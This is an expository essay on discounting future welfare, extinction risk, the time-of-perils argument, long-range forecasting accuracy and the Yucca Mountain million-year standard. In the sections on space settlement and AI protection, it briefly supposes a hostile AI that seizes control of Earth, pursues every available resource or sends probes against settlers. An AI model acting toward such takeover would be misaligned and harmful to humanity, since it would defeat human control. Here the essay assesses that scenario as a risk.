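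Discounting doesn't guarantee finite totals either. If the population grows by 1% a year and δ is 0.5%, discounted welfare still adds up without limit. For a future of any fixed length, even a trillion years, adding up undiscounted welfare satisfies anonymity, the Pareto principle, completeness and continuity.

The theorems also give no reason to choose one positive rate over another. If the population stays constant, the total is finite with a δ of 0.0001% a year as well as with 3%, and at the lower rate welfare ten thousand years from now keeps 99% of its weight.

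## Extinction risk as a reason to discount

Those theorems assume an endless future, but humanity might die out. Suppose that in every year humanity reaches, it has the same chance h of going extinct, called the extinction hazard. The chance that anyone is alive in t years is then (1 − h)^t, or roughly e^(−ht), so a planner who allows for this risk uses the same weights as someone who discounts at the rate h. If she also has a pure time preference at the rate δ, the two rates add, and welfare t years away gets the weight e^(−(δ + h)t).

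In an annex to the *Stern Review*, Stern interprets his discount factor as the probability that the world still exists. He assumes that the world would end through a random shock, such as a meteorite, unrelated to the policy under discussion. His rate of 0.1% a year implies a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century. He also calculates the extinction risk that higher rates would imply.

| Yearly hazard h | Chance of extinction within 100 years | Average time left |
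|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 1,000 years |
| 0.5% | 39% | 200 years |
| 1% | 63% | 100 years |
| 1.5% | 78% | 67 years |

If extinction risk were the only reason to discount future welfare, a rate of 1.5% a year would imply a 78% chance of extinction within a century. Stern finds that implausible, so anyone who uses this rate needs some reason besides extinction. The UK Treasury's 1% annual allowance for catastrophe would imply a 63% chance if it covered only extinction, but it also covers individual deaths and the risk that projects become obsolete.

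Stern admits that even 0.1% a year seems high, because it would be remarkable for humanity to have lasted so long at that rate. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, and the chance of surviving that long at 0.1% a year is about 1 in 10^130. The figure can only be right if the risk is far greater now than it was for most of our history. But if the risk has changed that much, we have no obvious reason to expect it to stay constant for the next ten thousand years.

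### Whether this is pure time preference under another name

Mintz-Woo defends a positive discount rate on welfare as a way of handling risk. In *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, he allows analysts to discount for an event their model leaves out if the policy does not affect the event's probability and if whatever follows the event is worth the same under every policy. For a carbon tax, extinction by asteroid meets both conditions. A plague may not, because the number of people it harms depends on population size, which earlier policies may have changed.

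The justification is that such events cancel out when we compare policies. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an asteroid will have ended humanity by 2126, whichever of two climate policies we adopt. The part of the future after the asteroid adds the same amount to the expected value of both policies, so an analyst comparing them can ignore it and multiply each policy's benefits in 2126 by 0.9. She doesn't have to decide how bad extinction is, which moral theories disagree about. Broome would rather list the possible scenarios with their probabilities, but Mintz-Woo answers that discounting gives the same ranking with less work. His sample rate for climate policy is 0.12% a year, of which 0.1% comes from Stern. The rest allows for events that would make climate policy irrelevant without killing anyone.

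Mintz-Woo (2019) treats "pure rate of time preference" as another, though misleading, name for the rate he defends. But a discount rate based on extinction risk differs from pure time preference in more than name. Suppose one planner has a pure time preference (δ) of 1% and is sure humanity will survive, while another has a δ of zero and believes there is a 1% risk of extinction each year. Both value an endless future of constant size at a hundred years of present welfare, and they agree about ordinary projects such as bridges and flood walls. If astronomers then discover that the risk is only half as large, the future becomes worth two hundred years of present welfare to the second planner but stays at a hundred for the first.

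People who discount for extinction risk and people with a pure time preference disagree about events that are certain. Broome objects that discounting would have led someone living before Caesar to judge the deaths in Caesar's wars worse than those in the World Wars, which killed far more people. Mintz-Woo replies that the earlier person could only guess at what would happen, whereas we know. That is a good answer for someone who discounts for risk, since she would agree that the World Wars were worse if she learned that both sets of wars would certainly occur. Someone with a pure time preference would still judge the deaths in Caesar's wars worse.

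Mintz-Woo hopes that a low positive rate will also prevent excessive moral demands on people alive now. It can't help much, because at 0.12% an endless future of constant size still counts as much as about 830 years of present welfare. He is unsure how far ahead the rate should apply. He thinks we can assign reasonable probabilities for perhaps fifty to a hundred years, and only tentatively suggests keeping the same rate for some time after that. Although this uncertainty hardly matters for climate models that stop in 2100, it matters a great deal for extinction, because nearly all the welfare that extinction might prevent would come later.

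Work on AI safety fails Mintz-Woo's first condition, but other extinction risks remain and limit how much future welfare a successful project can save.

### What cutting this century's risk is worth

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, calculates this limit. Suppose that each century of human life is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction, and count a century only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is

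v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

With r at 20%, which is about 0.22% a year, the future is worth four centuries. With r at 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth this century plus everything we can expect after it, or v + v(1 − r)/r, which equals v/r. The project therefore gains

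fr × v/r = fv.

The project's value does not depend on the level of risk. A higher risk gives the project more to remove but shortens the expected future it saves, and the two effects cancel exactly. Halving a risk of 20% is worth as much as halving a risk of 2%. Even a project that removed all of this century's risk would gain only v, because humanity would reach the next century safely but with the same prospects it has today.

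Many people who call for more work on existential risk also believe that the risk is high. Thorstad thinks these beliefs are in tension. If a project lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, a, it gains av/r, where v is the value of a century and r is the risk per century, so the project is worth less when the risk is higher. On the original assumption that humanity has a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting a billion years, the £1 billion of AI grants that would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points save a life for £1. If the risk is 20% in every century and ten billion people live in each, the grants save the equivalent of 500,000 lives, at £2,000 each. Even without pure time preference, that is close to the £2,500 it costs to save a life through the best programmes that help people now.

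Thorstad tries several changes to the model, which he attributes in an earlier paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. If later centuries are better or more populous, so that the second century is worth 2v, the third 3v and so on, the gain rises to fv/r. With r at 20%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century. If value instead grows with the square of the number of centuries, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. Growth raises the gain far more when risk is low. At 0.02% per century, the cut is worth 500 centuries with linear growth and 5 million with quadratic growth.

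Supposing that the project also lowers risk in all later centuries doesn't help much either. A permanent cut of one-tenth, from 20% to 18%, gains five-ninths of a century, and a permanent cut of nine-tenths gains 45 centuries. These benefits are large, but Thorstad thinks they may still fall short of the astronomical value that many longtermists claim for such work.

### A short time of perils

The result is very different if the risk will soon fall. Suppose it is 20% this century and 0.01% in every century after that. Surviving this century then gives humanity an expected 10,000 more centuries, instead of the five it would expect if the risk stayed at 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival from 80% to 82%. That adds 200 expected centuries (2% of 10,000), compared with 0.1 centuries if the risk stayed at 20%.

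The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period the time of perils. If it lasts N centuries at a risk r, and the risk then falls to s, Thorstad shows that cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s.

The first term covers welfare during the dangerous period and never exceeds fv. The second covers the safe period and can be enormous. It is the product of the extra chance of surviving this century, the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, and the value of a safe future. With r at 20% and f at one-tenth, the project is worth the following number of present centuries.

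| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2.0 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

So the period of high risk must be short, and the risk must then fall very low. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces it on each day of a year. The first should go to great trouble to make today safer, because she may well have a long life ahead. The second will almost certainly die within the year whatever she does today, so she might do better to enjoy the day.

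People who think extinction risk is high now therefore need a reason to expect it to be low in later centuries. This is awkward because they usually attribute today's risk to destructive new technologies, and later technologies will probably be even more powerful.

### Reasons to expect the danger to pass

One suggestion is that humanity will settle other planets. This would protect us well against natural disasters, since two planets are very unlikely to suffer asteroid impacts in quick succession. But Ord, whose estimates Thorstad quotes, puts total existential risk over the next century at 1 in 6 and natural risk at only 1 in 10,000. He attributes most of the risk to human activity, especially AI and engineered diseases. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could resist an AI able to take control of the whole Earth. Settlements in distant star systems might have years of warning,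 but humanity probably won't establish them for millennia, and if the risk of extinction is 20% a century, we have only about a 1% chance of lasting two thousand years.

Matthew Rendall replies in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) that some settlers would leave to get away from everyone else. They might refuse all contact with Earth, and only a few such settlements would have to survive for humanity to have a long future. Readers objected that a hostile AI could send a probe instead of a message, and that colonies might depend on Earth for supplies. Rendall thinks an attacker would need strange motives to cross the solar system to reach a few isolated settlers, though an AI that wanted every available resource would have such a motive.

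How much the settlements reduce extinction risk depends on whether they face the same dangers. If ten settlements each had a separate 20% risk per century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be about 1 in 10 million. But if one event had a 1% chance of killing everyone, the total risk could not fall below 1%, however many settlements there were. Distance protects settlements better from asteroids and diseases than from an AI that can travel between them.

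Better institutions might also lower the risk. Sagan thought we had become powerful faster than we had become wise, and Ord hopes that humanity will mature by growing more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad objects that neither explains how this would lower risk so far and so quickly. A government responsible for 5% of the world's population would have twenty times as many people to protect if it governed everyone, and the increase would be smaller for the government of a larger country. He concludes that unity could make preventing extinction at most twenty times as important to such governments, whereas risk must fall 2,000-fold to go from 20% to 0.01%. The comparison is loose, because twenty times as much concern need not lower risk by a factor of twenty, and a treaty that every state obeyed might remove some dangers altogether. His doubt that the improvement would last seems more serious.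 If risk stayed at 0.01% per century, humanity would survive for a million years on average, but no human institution has lasted more than a few thousand.

Growing wealth might also bring safety. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, as people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they move workers and research into safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he points out that risk in the model comes from consumption, while AI and engineered diseases become more dangerous as technology advances. Safety research can also create risks. For example, people who learn to deflect asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. And the model assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would prefer to leave the expense to the others.

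The remaining suggestion is that AI will end the danger. Thorstad sets it aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions for one paper. This leaves a large gap, since AI might counter human-made dangers within decades, and the other suggestions are weakest on speed and on human-made dangers.

Carl Shulman has described how such protection might work. AI systems that reliably did what people intended could police weapons and laboratories, and enforce treaties between states that had all inspected the systems. A rogue system would face vast numbers of loyal ones and find few unguarded resources to grow with. Shulman puts the remaining risk of extinction at around one in a million per century.

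That argument describes how AI protection could work, but no one has yet seen such a system in operation. A trillion copies of one system offer little protection if they all share the same flaw. Whoever controls the systems could misuse them, and a terrible order that no one could overturn would itself be an existential catastrophe. People must also survive the development of these systems, which many pessimists regard as the greatest danger. AI protection is still the most plausible route to a short time of perils, but it makes the hypothesis depend on the technology that causes much of the alarm.

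### Doubt about how long the danger will last

A planner who is unsure whether the time-of-perils hypothesis is true can calculate a project's value if risk stays high and its value if risk falls, then average the two by probability. Shulman, replying to another argument for a constant hazard, thinks humanity is more likely than not to reach a very safe state. Even odds of reaching it would only halve the expected length of a safe future, compared with certainty. Averaging in this way applies Weitzman's result about unknown interest rates to survival, and the discount rate for distant dates approaches the lowest plausible hazard rate.

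The table gives the value, in present centuries, of cutting a 20% risk this century by a tenth. If the safe state doesn't arrive after this century, the risk stays at 20%.

| Chance of reaching the safe state | Later risk 0.01% per century | Later risk one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5% | 1.1 | 100 |
| 5% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 200 | 20,000 |

Rendall's *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024) suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure our long-term survival. When a reader asked why he chose 5% rather than 0.5% or 50%, Rendall answered that it was simply his judgement. Nobody has data to settle the question. But even a 0.5% chance would make the project eleven times as valuable as it would be if risk were certain to stay at 20%, so Thorstad's conclusion requires great confidence that nothing will secure our long-term survival.

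Rendall also objects to treating every danger as one that returns each century. We face the risk of an asteroid impact for as long as we live on Earth, but we may face the transition to superintelligent AI only once. A 10% risk of extinction that occurs once leaves a 90% chance of surviving a thousand years, while a 10% risk in every century leaves a 35% chance. Superintelligent AI may also turn out to be impossible, in which case it poses no danger.

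Uncertainty about the size of a constant hazard has much the same effect. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, as Stern assumes, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand years. Rendall cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks this rate is at least ten times too high. If a planner considers 0.1% and 0.01% equally likely, the chance of lasting ten thousand years rises to about 18%, almost all of it from the possibility that the lower rate is correct.

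These averages assume, perhaps too generously, that a world in which a project prevents one catastrophe is as likely to reach safety as any other surviving world. States that avoid a nuclear war in 2040 may fight one in 2050 instead. A forum essay, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, tries to account for this by assuming a 10% chance that lasting safety is possible and a 10% chance that nothing else destroys us first. Together these make preventing a catastrophe a hundred times less valuable than if safety were sure to follow. The essay argues that this hardly matters when some estimates of the future population run to 10^52 people. But a calculation that depends on the largest population estimates is open to the objection about tiny probabilities of vast value, as is the last column of the table.

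If the later risk is 0.01%, cutting risk by a tenth is still worth about as much as two centuries like the present one after a hundredfold reduction in its value. That would justify a lot of spending, but would no longer outweigh every other good cause. One reader of the essay further concluded that the argument for reducing existential risk now depends on AI removing the other dangers, and that people who don't expect superintelligence have no reason to accept it.

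### Whether admitting the danger weakens the incentive to prevent it

Growiec and Prettner study how the prospect of extinction affects the patience of ordinary people, rather than that of a planner who cares about everyone. In their model, each person faces a chance m each year of dying alone and a chance h of dying with everyone else. Someone who cares only about herself discounts the future at about m + h a year, because it makes no difference to her whether everyone else dies too.

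Someone who values the welfare of her whole family line is more patient than a selfish person. If births replace deaths, her descendants will enjoy whatever she doesn't live to enjoy, so her own risk of death, m, doesn't affect her discount rate. She discounts only for the risk of extinction, h, which having children can't offset. If m is 1% and people learn that h is 1% rather than 0.1%, the selfish person's discount rate rises from about 1.1% to 2%, and the family-minded person's from 0.1% to 1%. Growiec and Prettner also consider someone who cares about descendants only in proportion to the genes they share with her. Her discount rate falls between the other two, because each child carries only half of her genes.

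From this they conclude that a greater danger of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it. A greater danger does weaken the case for a school or a railway, because people may not live to use it and building it does not reduce the hazard. But a prevention project lowers h, so its value depends on how much risk it removes as well as how much future it saves. The next table shows the value of three projects, in years of present welfare, to planners with and without pure time preference. The population is constant, and only the project changes the hazard.

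| Project | δ = 0, h = 0.1% | δ = 0, h = 1% | δ = 2%, h = 0.1% | δ = 2%, h = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the hazard for one year | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Halve the hazard for good | 1,000 | 100 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| Cut the hazard by 0.05 percentage points for one year | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.024 | 0.017 |

For the patient planner, a greater danger makes it less valuable to halve the hazard permanently, as Growiec and Prettner predict, but does not change the value of halving it for one year, which is again Thorstad's result. For the impatient planner, a greater danger makes halving the hazard about six or seven times as valuable. She already gave little weight to the distant future, so she loses little when it becomes less likely, and there is much more risk to remove. Since most people and governments are impatient, acknowledging a greater risk should usually increase their incentive to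 halve it. Only the project that removes a fixed number of percentage points loses value for both planners, and for the impatient one the loss is about 30%. If the danger is temporary, even that loss mostly disappears, because the future after it is no shorter than before.

Growiec and Prettner allow one exception to their paradox. People who believe a particular measure would lower the hazard can approve it and become more patient again. But hardly anyone would fund prevention without believing it might lower the hazard, so the exception covers nearly every case in which the paradox was supposed to matter.

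They also propose that their mechanism explains why governments spend so little on preventing catastrophes. This explanation doesn't fit well with their observation that governments act as if the risk of extinction were close to zero. People who don't acknowledge a danger can't have become impatient because of it, and denial seems enough to explain the low spending.

Their argument does apply to slow forms of prevention. Suppose a government sets up a training programme that will lower the hazard only after thirty years. The chance that extinction comes first is 3% if h is 0.1%, and 26% if h is 1%. A government that came to believe the higher figure for h would have reason to move money from such programmes to measures that work within a few years.

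## How well people forecast decades ahead and beyond

A government that sets up a thirty-year training programme today has to judge what the programme will have achieved by 2056. If nobody can do better than guess, giving future welfare its full weight is of little practical help. The evidence on how well people forecast that far ahead is thin, partly because old forecasts are hard to grade. In *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy reports that vague wording often makes it impossible to mark forecasts right or wrong, and that official bodies may have stopped measuring the quantity a forecaster predicted. Better evidence comes from researchers who wrote precise questions and waited for the outcomes.

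### Bombs and borders over 25 years

In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-informed generalists to forecast slow changes in world politics. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored their forecasts, the last of which came due in 2022. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 cases in which a border might move or a region might secede.

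The table gives Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. One baseline always predicts no change. The other gives every case a probability equal to the actual frequency of change over the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

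| Question and horizon | No change | True frequency | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

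Even at 25 years, specialists in nuclear proliferation had half the error of the better baseline. Specialists in border disputes did no better than generalists at any horizon. Compared with always predicting the true frequency, both border specialists and generalists had a third less error at five years, but only about a tenth less at 25.

A follow-up by the same researchers, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), measured how reliably forecasters gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Proliferation specialists scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while scores for forecasts about borders fell from 0.86 to 0.75. The researchers think proliferation is easier to forecast because a state needs certain technology and a strong motive to build a bomb, and specialists know the signs of both, whereas borders change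 for too many local reasons.

Tetlock chose slow-moving subjects to make forecasting easier, so the results probably overstate how well people forecast. About two-thirds of the answers were zero. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea crossed the nuclear threshold, and specialists had given each more than a 70% chance of doing so within 25 years. They also gave Iran a 52% chance, but it had not crossed the threshold by 2022.

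The 1997 group also estimated the risk of nuclear war. Proliferation specialists put it at 11% over 25 years, and the others put it at 18%. The specialists scored better because no war occurred, but they would have scored worse if one had broken out before 2007. Over a hundred years, the two groups gave almost the same estimates, 40% and 42%, so the specialists' better record does not help us choose between them.

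Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to the scores and extrapolated from them. On these curves, forecasts about borders become no better than a coin toss soon after fifty years, while nuclear proliferation specialists still do better than a coin toss after a hundred. Three data points are weak evidence for the hundred-year claim, and a coin toss is easy to beat when most countries never build a bomb.

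### The existential-risk tournament of 2022

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a larger exercise on threats to humanity as a whole. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on short-run questions, and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports large disagreements and hardly any convergence. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the superforecasters put the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the experts put it at 3%. A project that removed a tenth of this risk would be worth 7.5 times as much using the experts' figure as using the superforecasters'.

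By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute graded the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarized the main results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

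The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Short-run accuracy therefore didn't show whose views on long-run risk to trust, though FRI had hoped it would.

### Misses on AI

The forecasters did worst on progress in AI. The next table gives the average probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

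| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results depend on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Multiplying the probabilities would make the results about 65 times as likely on the experts' view as on the superforecasters', but only if the four were independent tests. Later forecasts have also been too low. On one hard coding benchmark, experts' median forecast for 2026 was a score of 14%, and a model has already scored 33%.

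Forecasts of when general AI will arrive now differ by more than twenty years. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus showed August 2028 for a "weakly general" system and October 2032 for a stricter version. FRI's expert panel, surveyed that spring, gave a median of 2050, assuming such AI arrives this century. The panel's definition was more demanding, requiring a system to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so part of the gap comes from different definitions of general AI.

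These misses show that able people trying hard can badly misjudge a fast-moving technology within three or four years. That weakens the case for rejecting a safety programme on the grounds that powerful AI is surely decades away. The same participants also expected too much change in some areas. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

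A wrong date doesn't refute every claim about the next ten thousand years. Whether general AI arrives in 2028 or 2050 could determine whether a thirty-year training programme is worth starting, but 22 years is about 0.2% of ten thousand. The value of preventing extinction over that period depends much more on how high the risk is and how long humanity would otherwise last than on that date. Forecasters who underestimated AI's performance on a mathematics test may have been right or wrong about both. Their errors are a reason for wide uncertainty about both, but not for raising or lowering our estimates.

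### Stretching a forecast further

The simplest way to look further ahead is to use a base rate, which means counting how often similar events have happened. The answer depends on what the forecaster counts as similar. Tetlock could have made nuclear proliferation look much rarer by adding Iceland and Fiji to his list of countries. The count is uninformative for events without precedent. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but few people conclude that the risk is zero. Anyone who counts past human extinctions will find none, because an extinction would have left nobody to do the counting.

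Extending a trend works well while its causes persist, but may give absurd results over centuries. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) lists a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow by 55% between 1975 and 2000, to 6.35 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Forecasters could get this close because nearly everyone alive in 2000 was either already alive in 1980 or had parents who were. But if the population kept growing by 55% every 25 years, it would reach 26 trillion by 2475.

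Planners who distrust trends often write scenarios instead. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes one in which great powers stumble into a biological and nuclear war in the 2030s and kill at least 600 million people. A scenario can reveal a gap in a country's defences. It can also mislead, because each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true. If a story needs five steps, and each has a 60% chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole story has about an 8% chance of coming true.

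A conditional forecast links a distant outcome to a sign that people can check soon. Karger and colleagues give an example from 2015, when experts picked three early signs of a scenario in which AI disrupts office work by about 2040. They wanted signs that would track the outcome closely without duplicating one another. The Forecasting Research Institute later applied the idea to existential catastrophe from AI. It brought together 22 people, some of whom put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and others at 0.12%. It had them look for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds as much as possible.

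The gap is hard to close this way. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic needs evidence about 200 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Eight independent signs, each twice as likely if catastrophe is coming, would be enough. But real signs are rarely independent, and no one can check how strongly any of them points to extinction, because there are no past human extinctions to compare them with. So even if the signposts show that someone was wrong about AI in 2030, she can still keep her view of 2100.

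### Short-run results that stand in for long-run ones

Someone choosing a policy needs to predict what difference it will make, which is a separate task from predicting what will happen. Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects* describes such predictions as understudied and proposes testing them on seven randomised trials that had run for five to ten years. There is more evidence for shorter periods. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, examined 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated the effects, but their average forecast predicted fairly well which effects would be larger. More confident forecasters were less accurate.

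Economists can also estimate a long-run effect from early results by using a surrogate index (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025, *The Surrogate Index*). Suppose researchers give cash to some parents of eight-year-olds and want to know two years later how many more of the children will finish school at 18 as a result. They use data on other children, whose later schooling is already known, to build a formula that predicts finishing school from enrolment, test scores and height at age ten. They then apply the formula to the children in the experiment. The estimated effect is the difference between the average predictions for families that received cash and those that didn't.

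The estimate is correct only if the cash affects graduation entirely through the early results the researchers measured, and if those results predict graduation in the same way in both groups. If the money also makes children more confident, and this helps them later without affecting their test scores at ten, the method will miss part of the benefit.

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, compared the method's estimates with the true effects in nine trials in poorer countries, 5 to 20 years after the programmes began. On average, the method recovered little more than half of the true effect. They attribute this mainly to unmeasured causal paths, and their evidence doesn't settle whether the error grows with the time gap. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) points out that the method can also overestimate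 effects. If people in the historical data received further help later on, the formula attributes the benefits of that help to the early results.

Nobody can apply the method to the year 2500, because it requires a comparison group whose long-run outcomes we already know. Historians might supply rough substitutes for a few questions, such as how long laws or religions last, but not for human extinction.

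Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* describes how unreliable estimates can lead a planner to give distant effects less weight, even if she has no pure time preference. Suppose that before looking at any evidence, she expects a project's effect to be around zero, give or take 1 unit. An estimate of its short-run effect is 1, with a typical error of 1, so her best guess becomes 0.5. An estimate of its effect in a hundred years is 10, with a typical error of 10, so her best guess becomes 10 × 1/(1 + 100), or about 0.1. Although the second estimate is ten times as large as the first, it leads to a best guess only a fifth as large. How quickly estimates lose weight as they reach further ahead depends on how quickly their errors grow.

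### Questions that nobody will live to check

People get better at forecasting when they find out how accurate they were and have something to gain from being right, but long-range questions remove both the feedback and the incentive. In the tournament *Forecasting Our World in Data*, Metaculus asked 20 professional forecasters and the public about technology and human progress over the next century. Few of the participants will live to see the last answers. At an interest rate of 5%, a prize of £1,000 in 2100 is worth about £27 today, and less to someone who doesn't expect to live long enough to collect it.

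Accuracy is even harder to reward in forecasts of extinction, because a forecaster can be paid only if it doesn't happen. Suppose she thinks the risk is 3% and will receive more money the lower her Brier score. If she is paid, humanity has survived, so her score is the square of the probability she gave. She therefore earns the most by answering zero, whatever she believes.

Surviving to 2100 also wouldn't show whether the people who gave a 3% risk or those who gave 0.4% were right, a question raised in Astral Codex Ten. Survival has a probability of 97% on the first view and 99.6% on the second, so it would favour the second by a factor of only 1.03.

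Karger and colleagues suggest a partial substitute called reciprocal scoring. Organisers randomly divide skilled forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. The teams get their scores within days, and if they can't collude, each member's best strategy should be to work out what a careful person would conclude. This rewards effort, but it can't expose a mistake that both teams share. If two teams of superforecasters had been asked in 2022 to predict each other's views on the Mathematical Olympiad, both could have scored very well by answering about 2%.

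### A safety standard for a million years

Some officials have had to set a very long horizon anyway. In 1992 the US Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write a safety standard for burying nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, in line with advice from the National Academy of Sciences. The academy advised in 1995 that the standard cover the period of greatest risk, and thought that scientists could assess the site's geology for about a million years. The EPA's 2001 standard covered only 10,000 years. A federal appeals court struck down that limit in 2004 because it departed from the academy's advice.

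The EPA's 2008 standard for nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain covers a million years. It limits a person's yearly dose from the waste to 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirem after that. The agency justified the looser limit on the grounds that the calculations become more uncertain over time. If we read it as a discount anyway, people 10,000 years from now get 15% of the weight of people today, which implies a rate of only about 0.02% a year. At the UK Treasury's rate of 0.5%, they would get less than one part in a billion trillion, and there would be hardly any reason to protect them.

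To show that the site would meet these limits, the Department of Energy had to model changes in geology, groundwater and climate on "cautious but reasonable" assumptions. The modeling had to include earthquakes, volcanic activity and the corrosion of the waste containers. For the period after 10,000 years, the department could represent climate change as a constant climate with more water flowing through the repository.

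The EPA told the department to assume that society, human biology, knowledge and technology would stay as they were when it applied for a licence, rather than predict how they would change. The department had to calculate the dose for an imaginary person who lives above the most contaminated groundwater, drinks two litres of it a day, and eats and lives like today's residents of nearby Amargosa Valley. It also had to calculate what would happen if someone drilling for water accidentally pierced a container, without estimating how likely that was.

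The million-year calculation estimates the dose that people like us would receive if they lived near the repository, rather than predicting what will happen to anyone. This is a sensible test of a repository because rock and water behave in much the same way whoever lives above them. A similar calculation for AI would have little value, because the effects of AI on the distant future depend mostly on society, knowledge and technology. The EPA held those factors constant because nobody could predict them.

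## When a present choice could matter for thousands of years

A planner who gives full weight to people in the year 5000 has reason to consider them only if her choice will still affect them and she can judge whether the effect is good or bad. Some lasting effects don't meet both conditions. A metal box in a stable orbit around the Sun may still be there in a million years without making anyone better off. A couple who have a child today will probably change who is alive in the year 5000, but nobody can say whether that will be for the better.

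### Whether effects fade

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves rejects the suggestion, made by the philosophers G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart, that the effects of an act shrink with time, so that we can mostly ignore the distant ones. Smart compared these to the furthest ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. But if you stop to help an old woman across the road, you both get home slightly later and delay other people by a few seconds along the way. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, who spends a lifetime doing different things and has different children, so you change the identities of more people in each generation.

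These effects are also unlikely to cancel out. If an act has many independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of welfare, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of their number, from about 8 units for 100 effects to about 80 for 10,000. The total effect of helping the old woman will therefore probably be far larger than the help itself, and is about equally likely to be good or bad.

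Our ability to predict the effects of an act fades the further ahead we look. Suppose an act will make people in some later year either better or worse off by an amount v. We predict that they will be better off, and the probability that we are right is q. The expected benefit is then qv − (1 − q)v, or (2q − 1)v. That is 0.8v if q is 90%, 0.2v if q is 60%, and zero if q is 50%. The expected benefit shrinks as our predictions get less reliable, even though the size of the effect stays the same.

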